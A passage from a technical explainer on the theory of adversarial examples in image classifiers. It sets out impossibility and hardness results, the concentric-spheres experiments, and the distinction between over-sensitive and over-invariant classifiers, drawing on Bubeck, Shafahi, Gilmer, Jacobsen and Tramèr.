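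But interference can't cause every adversarial example. A linear classifier with two input coordinates and one score doesn't have to represent many features in few dimensions, yet it is easy to fool if it relies heavily on a faint coordinate. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers of 3s and 7s were vulnerable for much the same reason.

### What less interference would cost

The implied defence is to reduce the overlap between features by storing fewer features or adding dimensions. To remove all overlap, Gorton and Lewis's toy model would have to drop 80 of its 100 features or grow from 20 hidden units to 100. ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so its last layer would have to nearly double in width to give every class its own direction. Elhage and colleagues tried to eliminate superposition in a toy model by adversarial training, and succeeded only when the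 attacks were 80% as large as the inputs.

Opposite pairs may be a more compact compromise, since they store two features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the trend predicted. Another option is to penalise overlap during training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that reducing overlap in a language model makes it easier to change one feature without disturbing others, but left open whether reducing overlap would also help against attacks.

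Weight decay, the remedy for tilt type 2, might worsen interference. When Stevinson and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. Attacks then followed the overlaps between classes more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers didn't report whether robust accuracy also fell, so the result is a reason to measure robustness when raising weight decay, but not to avoid raising it.

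Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and capacity is unavoidable, because superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one. Bereska and colleagues' results with wide networks suggest that engineers who can add neurons may be able to gain robustness without losing features.

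## Sorting by what prevents a robust classifier

Wider networks and better training can only produce a robust classifier if one exists and training can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known method has failed:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Identifying one requires too much training data.
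3. Limited data would be enough in principle, but identifying one from them requires too much computation.
4. "We just have not found the right algorithm yet."

The four reasons describe a learning task, so they can't be used to categorise a single altered photograph. Bubeck and colleagues call them mutually exclusive, which is true for a given task and perturbation budget. A different budget can change which reason applies, because no classifier is robust once an attacker can turn every image the same grey.

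The follow-up paper *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added a case missing from the list. A robust classifier may exist, and engineers may even know its definition, but computing its answer for a single input may take too long.

### Concentration of measure

The usual argument for the first obstacle starts from a fact about high-dimensional spaces. Take a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and mark one half of it. The share of the surface within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the marked half is at least

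$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

In three dimensions, a step of 0.1 brings about 55% of the surface within reach, barely more than the marked half. In 500 dimensions it brings at least 94.8% within reach, and in 3,072 dimensions all but about one part in seven million. The squared coordinates of every point add up to 1, so when there are many coordinates, each is usually tiny and almost every point lies close to the equator. Any other region that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the surface within reach as a half sphere does. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

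Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied the idea to images, which are points in a cube because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest probability density that images of this class reach anywhere. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

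$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube, so nearly every point is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The remaining points are safe, but their volume is tiny, so the class can't have much probability there unless its density is very high.

If the images filled the cube evenly, $U$ would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples for 99.3% of them at a budget of 1. This would be a small change, since the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is 55. But if every pixel of the class is confined to half of its range, the density is $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 26. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart, so an attacker with that budget could usually replace the whole image. The formula is the same for $L_\infty$,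 and at the usual budget of 8/255 it guarantees nothing even when $U = 1$.

Whether robust image classifiers can exist therefore depends on how concentrated the images are. To investigate this, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. They proved that the smallest perturbation that defeats every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$, as does the $L_2$ length of the image, so resolution alone makes the task no harder. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, but this must be due to a weakness in their training. Digits of 56×56 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs have almost the same number of dimensions, but networks for the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs.

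Copying pixels is an artificial way to raise resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) instead downscales high-resolution images in steps, so the number of pixels varies while the content stays the same. As resolution rose, the share of the cube that each class occupied shrank exponentially. $U$ must then grow exponentially, which can make the guarantee empty. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolution, for both ordinary and robustness-enhanced networks. Forcing a chosen wrong label required only slightly more distortion than causing any error at all, and this difference shrank as resolution rose.

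So the vulnerability is real, but the theorem doesn't explain it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with $n$. Real images seem to meet this condition, but it doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because localised classes can still lie too close together.

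### The concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues' dataset of concentric spheres is often cited as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors with PGD, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that its true label could not change. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a given point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

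They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only about doubles the distance. Networks of three designs came close to this limit, so they could become much more robust only by making dramatically fewer errors.

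But a classifier for this task can get rid of its errors completely. Bubeck and colleagues point out that it only has to measure the length of the input, for example by putting the boundary at 1.15. Gilmer and colleagues themselves trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which gives it an ellipsoidal boundary,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did. After training on one million points, more than 300 of the 500 were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. On a random point the errors in the coefficients cancel out, while an attacker can look for a point where they add up.

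Even when the same network started from a perfect solution, further training reduced the average loss but brought adversarial examples back within 1,000 steps.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the task without measuring length. Its method connects any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. Points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart and form one large cluster, while those on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart and remain isolated. A nearest-neighbour classifier did well on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's parallel squares but fails here, because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner sphere's points, at 1.64, than to others on its own sphere.

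The first obstacle therefore does not apply to the spheres. They show that a network can be almost perfect on random tests and still have errors near most inputs. Which of the other obstacles applies depends on the method, since more data was enough for the quadratic network but not for the ordinary one.

### Changed predictions and true errors

The two theorems use different definitions of an adversarial example. Under the prediction-change definition, an altered input $x'$ counts if $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Under the error-region definition, it counts if $f(x')$ differs from the true label of $x'$ itself.

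The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not use the true label of $x'$, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. If the true classes are two halves of the cube and images are spread evenly across it, most images have members of the other class nearby. Correct changes of prediction then count as adversarial examples under the theorem, as they did under the narrow definition for the perfect spam filter.

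Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The inevitability theorems that use this definition, including the one for the spheres, start with a classifier that makes some errors and show that most inputs lie near an error. They imply that robustness requires extremely high accuracy, not that it is impossible.

The definitions nearly agree for photographs and tiny budgets, which also limits what the first theorem implies about photographs. If the true label stays the same within $\varepsilon$ of nearly every photograph, then the rule "give each image its true label" is a robust classifier. The theorem covers every classifier, including this one, so it can't guarantee adversarial examples at that budget.

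### Is human vision a counterexample?

People seem to apply such a rule, which Bubeck and colleagues take as evidence against the first obstacle. They consider a model by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues in which a smooth function $g$ turns Gaussian noise into images. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, no classifier can resist image changes of about size $L$. Since people resist small changes, Bubeck and colleagues suggest that, for real images, $L$ must be too large for the result to matter.

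One good example of a robust classifier would be enough for the argument, but the argument is partly circular. The true label is by definition the one that people assign, so people as a group can't be wrong about it. However, their answers also stay the same when the pixels change slightly, and that observation isn't circular.

Even that observation comes from weak tests. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, so attacks on people rely on transfer from computer models. A neural network that had survived only transfer attacks would not count as robust. Bubeck and colleagues cite work on images designed to fool both people and computers, and acknowledge that human error isn't zero.

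Human vision is still good evidence that a robust classifier exists for changes too small to notice. It is also some evidence against the added case, where a robust classifier takes too long to run, because people recognise objects quickly. We can infer much less from it about the second and third obstacles, because a brain starts with evolved structure and nobody knows how much data or computation training would need to get the same result.

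### Too little data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness can require more training data than accuracy. In their task, each class consists of a fixed average image plus Gaussian noise in each of $d$ pixels, and the distance between the averages is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. As Bubeck and colleagues summarise the result, one training image is enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed to resist perturbations within a constant $L_\infty$ budget grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$.

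An example with 10,000 pixels shows where the gap comes from. The average image of one class has entries of +1 and −1, the average image of the other class has the opposite signs, and each pixel has added noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner uses one labelled image as its weights. On new images, the score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always positive. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.5 can therefore lower the score by about 20,000, which reverses nearly every prediction.

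If the learner averages 25 images instead, the noise in the weights falls from 5 to 1 and their average size falls to about 1.2. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,800, and nearly every prediction is unchanged. Noise in the weights hardly affects accuracy on clean images because it mostly cancels out, but an attacker can choose changes to the image that make the noise add up.

Bubeck and colleagues also proved that the gap can't be enormous. Suppose we have a list of possible tasks, each with a robust classifier. A learner can try each classifier on the training data and keep the one that fails least often under attack. The number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. The task of Schmidt and colleagues has about $2^d$ versions, so a number of images proportional to $d$ is enough.

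They present this as evidence against the second obstacle, but it only rules out the need for astronomical amounts of data. For images that a neural network could generate, their bound on the number of training images needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. A generator with 10 million weights and 20 layers gives a bound of 200 million images, before constants and logarithms, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A shortage of data could therefore still explain much of the problem in practice. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the leading defences on RobustBench add images from diffusion models to the training set, which fits this explanation.

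### Too much computation

Trying $2^d$ classifiers one by one would take far too long, and Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which they believe no method is much faster. Each input is Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, except along $k$ secret directions, where it follows one of two other distributions, depending on the class. Both distributions match a Gaussian in their mean, variance and many higher moments, but their values cluster around different points. Anyone who knows the directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, but without them both classes look like the same noise.

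An extra coordinate makes the task easy for an ordinary learner. It is 0 in one class and a small number $\rho$ in the other, so a classifier can be right every time using it alone. An attacker with a budget above $\rho$ can switch it from one value to the other, so a robust classifier has to find the secret directions instead. About $d$ training examples contain enough information to find them. The extra coordinate is an extreme case of a non-robust feature.

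The proof of hardness applies to statistical-query algorithms. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and most other standard methods work this way. Because the two classes match Gaussian noise so closely, almost every query returns nearly the same average for both, and finding the directions takes exponentially many queries.

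The follow-up paper covers all polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but it relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography. One class consists of random bits. The other consists of a random seed followed by the output of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which uses the product $N$ of two secret primes to turn the seed into bits that look random. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the output from the seed and recognise the class. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are remainders of squares on division by $N$ without knowing its factors. If it is true, no efficient learner without the primes does much better than guessing.

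The classes are also far apart. In a simpler version, a generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000 bits, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. A random string almost certainly differs from every possible output in more than 100 places. A classifier that looks for the nearest possible output can therefore tolerate changes comparable in size to the input, but computing its answer would take far too long.

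Bubeck and colleagues say that a classifier can be both this robust and efficient in the version with secret primes. But their argument for efficiency relies on reading the seed, which an attacker with such a large budget could alter. Storing the seed in an error-correcting code would probably fix this.

### Do the assumptions still stand?

The statistical-query result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, so progress on other problems can't refute it. It could become irrelevant if someone solved the task with a method outside the statistical-query model, such as one that exploits exact algebraic relations between examples.

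The quadratic residuosity assumption would fail if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs in October 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis is false. Neither result by Bubeck and colleagues relies on that hypothesis. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Cogentic system proved a faster worst-case bound for factoring in November, the first improvement on the best proven bound since 1992. The new bound is still well above polynomial time. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), an industry expert noted that it removes unproven assumptions from the analysis of a known method without making attacks faster.

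In the same week, rumours spread that an AI company could factor integers in polynomial time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose remarks had prompted the rumours, rejected the claim that anyone had a practical method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). The assumption therefore still stands for ordinary computers in early December 2026. A large quantum computer would invalidate it, because it could factor in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026).

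A bigger doubt is whether results for either task apply to photographs. Both tasks were designed to hide the robust signal, and nothing suggests that the differences between cats and dogs are cryptographically hidden. Bubeck and colleagues themselves call hardness for natural data the most important open question. Their results prove that the third obstacle can occur, but don't establish whether it occurs in image recognition.

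### Networks that are fragile before training

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, used concentration of measure to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to typical inputs. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, apply the same small filters across the whole image. The proof does not show how to find the adversarial examples.

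*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that, for an input $x$ with $d$ dimensions, a single gradient step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ reverses a convolutional network's answer with probability at least 95%. Ignoring constants, this is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. It is essentially the shortest possible distance, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

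The core of the proof has three parts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in size, and the gradient has a length of at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so it keeps at least two thirds of that length. Following it for the whole distance changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which is enough to reverse its sign.

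The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The weights are also untrained, so the result can't support the first three obstacles, which concern the data. It does show that these networks are not robust by default, and that any robustness has to come from training.

### The dimension of class regions

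Salvatore and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, which concerns how much of the input space a trained network assigns to each class. They define a class region as all inputs to which the network gives at least 90% probability of belonging to the class. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability reaches that threshold. They then measure the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each principal direction and compute the participation ratio,

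$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a value of 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the class regions had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. The natural images of a class had about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by one based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's class regions had over 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural images had about 20. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. The most robust still had about 250 dimensions, and their samples began to be recognisable as horses, dogs and deer only in the lowest-dimensional classes.

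Salvatore and colleagues explain the connection by modelling a class region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$. If $R$ is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2.$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these directions, the squared distance between the random point and the centre averages 1/6. The second term is how far the point lies outside the ellipsoid in the remaining directions. In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

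The formula also shows that a region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to come close to most points, because if $R$ is close to zero, the two terms add up to $D/6$ whatever $d$ is. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is fourteen times the usual $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid model therefore suggests why class regions might be nearer than one would expect, but it doesn't explain why such tiny perturbations are enough to reach them.

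The comparison with natural images may not be fair. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short distance and the samples are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension is high. For a robust network, the search has to go further and changes the noise more. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search went, which is closely related to robustness.

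The comparison represents human perception with photographs from a dataset, which are only some of the images that people would confidently call a cat. The full set also includes drawings, odd colours and cats in front of random patterns, and would have more dimensions. People can also answer "none of these", while a CIFAR-10 network has to divide its probability among ten classes. Still, people would not call random noise a cat, and an ordinary network does so with high confidence after a small change to the noise. This mismatch would remain under a fairer measure, though its size might change.

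The 90% threshold may also affect the correlation. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to real images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks assign 95% or more, so a robust network needs unusually strong evidence to reach the threshold. Measuring each network at its own typical confidence would test how much this matters.

Even a fair measurement would not show whether lower-dimensional class regions make a network more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained to have such regions, and adversarial training could lower their dimension as a side effect of making the network less sensitive. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other method and check with adaptive attacks whether robustness improved. Until that is done, the dimension of class regions usefully describes how networks differ from people, but it is not an established cause of adversarial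 examples.

### What a defender can do about each obstacle

If no robust classifier exists at the chosen budget, more training cannot produce one, and the defender has to change the task. One way is to restrict what the attacker can alter, for example by adding a second sensor. Another is to let the classifier decline to answer, which Shafahi and colleagues list as a way around their theorem. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" category, so this only makes sense where a refusal does less harm than a wrong answer. Before changing the task, the defender should check how the impossibility result defines an adversarial example, since a prediction that changes along with the true label needs no defence.

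A shortage of data is easier to recognise. A network that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones was probably trained on too few examples, and more photographs or good synthetic images should help. If attacks also succeed on its training images, more data of the same kind probably won't solve the problem.

A bigger computer would help little with an intractable task, because the work grows exponentially. Knowledge from outside the training data does help. In the cryptographic example, someone who knows the primes can supply a classifier that no learner could have found. For images, the equivalent would be building in facts about how objects, lighting and cameras produce a picture.

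The fourth obstacle is the most hopeful. Progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that it and a lack of data together accounted for at least part of the early failures. In 2018 the best defence that Bubeck and colleagues could cite had less than 50% accuracy under attack, while one of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches 71.07% at a budget of 8/255. The right response is to keep trying new designs and training methods, and to test them with adaptive attacks. On the spheres, a network that squares its inputs found a perfect solution where a standard one with the same amount of data did not, which shows how much the design can matter.

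## Sorting by error: too sensitive or too invariant

On all the measures of robustness so far, a classifier scores better if it keeps its answer when an attacker changes the image. Keeping the answer is right only if the true label stays the same. A classifier can therefore be too sensitive, changing its answer when people would not change theirs, or too invariant, keeping its answer when people would change theirs.

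### Two kinds of error

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced this distinction. Start from an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, and let $\mathcal{O}$ give the true label. An altered image $x^*$ is a sensitivity-based example if

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x),$$

and an invariance-based example if

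$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x).$$

Tramèr and colleagues add a budget, $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$, to both definitions. The budget rules out a trivial attack, in which a single 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 serves as an invariance-based example for every 8 in the dataset. The paper also requires that people recognise an invariance-based example as belonging to some other class, so a digit smudged beyond recognition doesn't count.

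The type depends on the starting image as well as the final one, so the rule sorts pairs of images. The misread 3 is a sensitivity-based example if the attacker started from another 3, and an invariance-based one if the attacker started from an 8.

A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it is useless. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that even a nearly perfect classifier can have both sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples. They return to the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures the length of the input but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it makes almost no errors on random points.

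An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can increase the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. For a typical point this takes an $L_2$ change of about 0.70, and the classifier's prediction stays the same. An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can stay on it while shifting length from the visible coordinates to the ignored ones, until the classifier assigns the point to the inner sphere. An evaluator who searched along each sphere only for changed predictions would find no errors on the inner one.

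In the 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance on photographs with an invertible network, which can also run backwards from its outputs to an image. The classifier uses 1,000 of the outputs as scores for ImageNet's classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks of the time. A gradient search produced much the same effect in a standard network.

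They blame the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence once it has enough to predict the label. If fur texture identifies the dogs in the training set, the network can ignore their shape. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored outputs, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This forces information about the label into the class scores. They proved that this works if, among other conditions, the attack doesn't make the ignored outputs more informative about the label.

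### When distance and judgement disagree

Tramèr and colleagues make the stronger claim that defending against sensitivity-based examples can create invariance-based ones. This can happen whenever the distance that defines the budget does not match human judgement.

Suppose that redrawing one stroke turns a 3 into a 5 and has an $L_2$ size of 4, while shifting the 3 sideways by two pixels has a size of 8 but people still read it as a 3. Training with a budget of 3 doesn't cover the shift, so the classifier may be too sensitive to it. Raising the budget to 8 covers the shift but also teaches the classifier to call the 5 a 3, so no budget prevents both errors.

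The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an $L_2$ change of 19. Random noise with the same $L_2$ norm was imperceptible.

They prove that solving this problem with a perfect measure of distance would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image $x$, all images of the same class are closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Given such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

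This rules out a perfect measure, but a useful one could still exist. Alignment requires every cat, in any pose and against any background, to be closer to every other cat than to any dog. A defender needs only a measure and a budget that include the changes an attacker is likely to make and exclude those that alter the true label.

### Redrawing digits within the budget

To test whether robust classifiers are too invariant, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from MNIST until people read them differently. For each test digit, their automated method takes training digits of other classes and, without using the classifier, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them to find the closest match. Under $L_\infty$, it then moves every pixel of the test digit towards the match as far as the budget allows.

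Under $L_0$, the attack clusters the pixels that differ substantially and tries changing different combinations of clusters. It then uses a generative model to pick the most convincing result. This avoids unnecessary changes, such as thickening the bottom of an 8 when erasing part of its left side is enough to make a 3. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

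| Budget | Automated | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 55% | – |
| $L_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The judges all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two. The difference between 37% and 88% shows that the automated search missed many possible changes of label.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often classifiers gave the new label to the digits that people had relabelled:

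| Classifier | $L_\infty$ changes of 0.3 | $L_\infty$ changes of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that rounds pixels to black or white | 0% | 8% |

The defended classifiers did worse at both budgets. The figures may be higher at 0.4 because a bigger change is more likely to change a classifier's answer. The samples are small, since only 21 of the 100 automated digits at 0.3 met the 70% threshold. A classifier can also fail this test by switching to a third class, so the undefended network's errors may not all come from invariance.

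Rounding clearly shows how a defence can cause the problem. Take a white 1 on a black background, and add the remaining strokes of a 4 in grey at a brightness of 0.4. A person sees a 4. Rounding at 0.5 turns the grey strokes black again, so the network receives the original 1.

A further experiment varied the budget used in adversarial training from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. Invariance also extended further beyond the training budget than robustness did. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at that budget but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 was too invariant to changes of 0.3 and more.

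### A correct proof about the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified defence. It came with a proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, no $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4 could alter the correct prediction. On the 100 automated digits at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made digits, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time.

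There was no mistake in the proof. For each certified digit $x$ with label $y$, it establishes that

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.4.$$

The proof guarantees that $f(x+\delta) = y$ for every permitted change $\delta$, but a user wants $f(x+\delta) = \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)$, where $\mathcal{O}$ gives the true label. The two conditions are equivalent only while the true label remains $y$. If a permitted change turns a certified 3 into a 5, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label the 5 as a 3.

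The figures of 63% and 12% also equal 100% minus the shares that people relabelled, 37% and 88%. Any classifier that never changed its answer would have scored about the same, so the figures depend more on the budget than on this classifier. Because the 50 hand-altered digits were a random sample, 12% is also a rough upper bound on the classifier's accuracy, judged by human labels, against an attacker who may make any change within the budget.

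A classifier that read every digit exactly as people do would score at most about 12% on robust accuracy, the usual measure, at a budget of 0.4, because some change within that budget would alter its answer for about 88% of digits. The certified classifier would score 75 percentage points higher. A better proof technique can't correct this ranking, because the error is in the choice of budget.

### Overly robust features

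Surprisingly, a classifier can be this invariant and still label ordinary test digits correctly. This requires, among other things, that no two training digits of different classes lie within the perturbation budget of each other. MNIST meets this condition because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so it never contains a faint 4 drawn over a 1.

The classifier also needs some pattern that predicts the label even after large changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. One example is the number of bright pixels. It should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in handwriting generally, but it is a fairly good one in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect it.

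They constructed a toy distribution with such a feature. Each input belongs to class $z = +1$ or $-1$, and its coordinates are

$$x_1 = \tfrac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12(1 + \tfrac1k)\\ -z & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\tfrac{z}{\sqrt d},\, k\big).$$

The sign of $x_1$ is the true label by definition. The parameter $k$ controls how unreliable the other coordinates are. It is large in the world at large, but only slightly above 1 in the dataset, because whoever collected the data removed unusual cases. The table gives the results for $k = 100$ in the world, $k = 1.1$ in the dataset and $d = 10{,}000$:

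| Coordinates | Agree with the true label in the world | Agree in the dataset | Change per coordinate needed to reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 50.5% | 95.5% | 1 |
| $x_3$ to $x_{10{,}002}$, added up | 54% | 83% | about 0.01 on average |

The many weak coordinates are non-robust features. If a few training labels are wrong, the best classifier for the dataset gives these coordinates some weight, so a small attack can mislead it. The coordinate $x_2$ causes the opposite problem by making a classifier too invariant. Suppose an engineer trains for robustness with a budget of 0.99. An attacker with that budget can reverse $x_1$ but not $x_2$, so a classifier that uses only $x_2$ has 95.5% robust accuracy on the dataset. But this classifier ignores $x_1$, and any change to $x_1$ of more than 0.5 reverses the true label, so an attacker can make the classifier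 wrong on every input.

If the engineer knows that $x_2$ shouldn't matter, the remedy is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data. Randomising every coordinate except $x_1$ leaves $x_1$ as the only useful one. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each image before adding the worst perturbation they could find. As they expected, this made high robust accuracy harder to achieve at large budgets, where achieving it requires mislabelling some digits. The networks also agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network, so augmentation reduced the excess invariance without removing it.

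### Is this only a problem with MNIST?

A budget of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 40% of its brightness range, while the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is about 3%. One could reasonably object that Tramèr and colleagues chose a budget nobody should use and a dataset that hardly resembles photographs.

They reply that MNIST was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust networks, and that the same conflict will appear elsewhere as robustness improves. Their evidence from photographs used budgets several times larger than usual. On ImageNet, an $L_\infty$ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class, but the usual budget is 4/255. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, but the usual budget is 8/255. In 2020 the objection was largely right about the standard benchmarks. However,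 training on digits with budgets below 0.1 had already made networks more invariant, which the objection did not explain.

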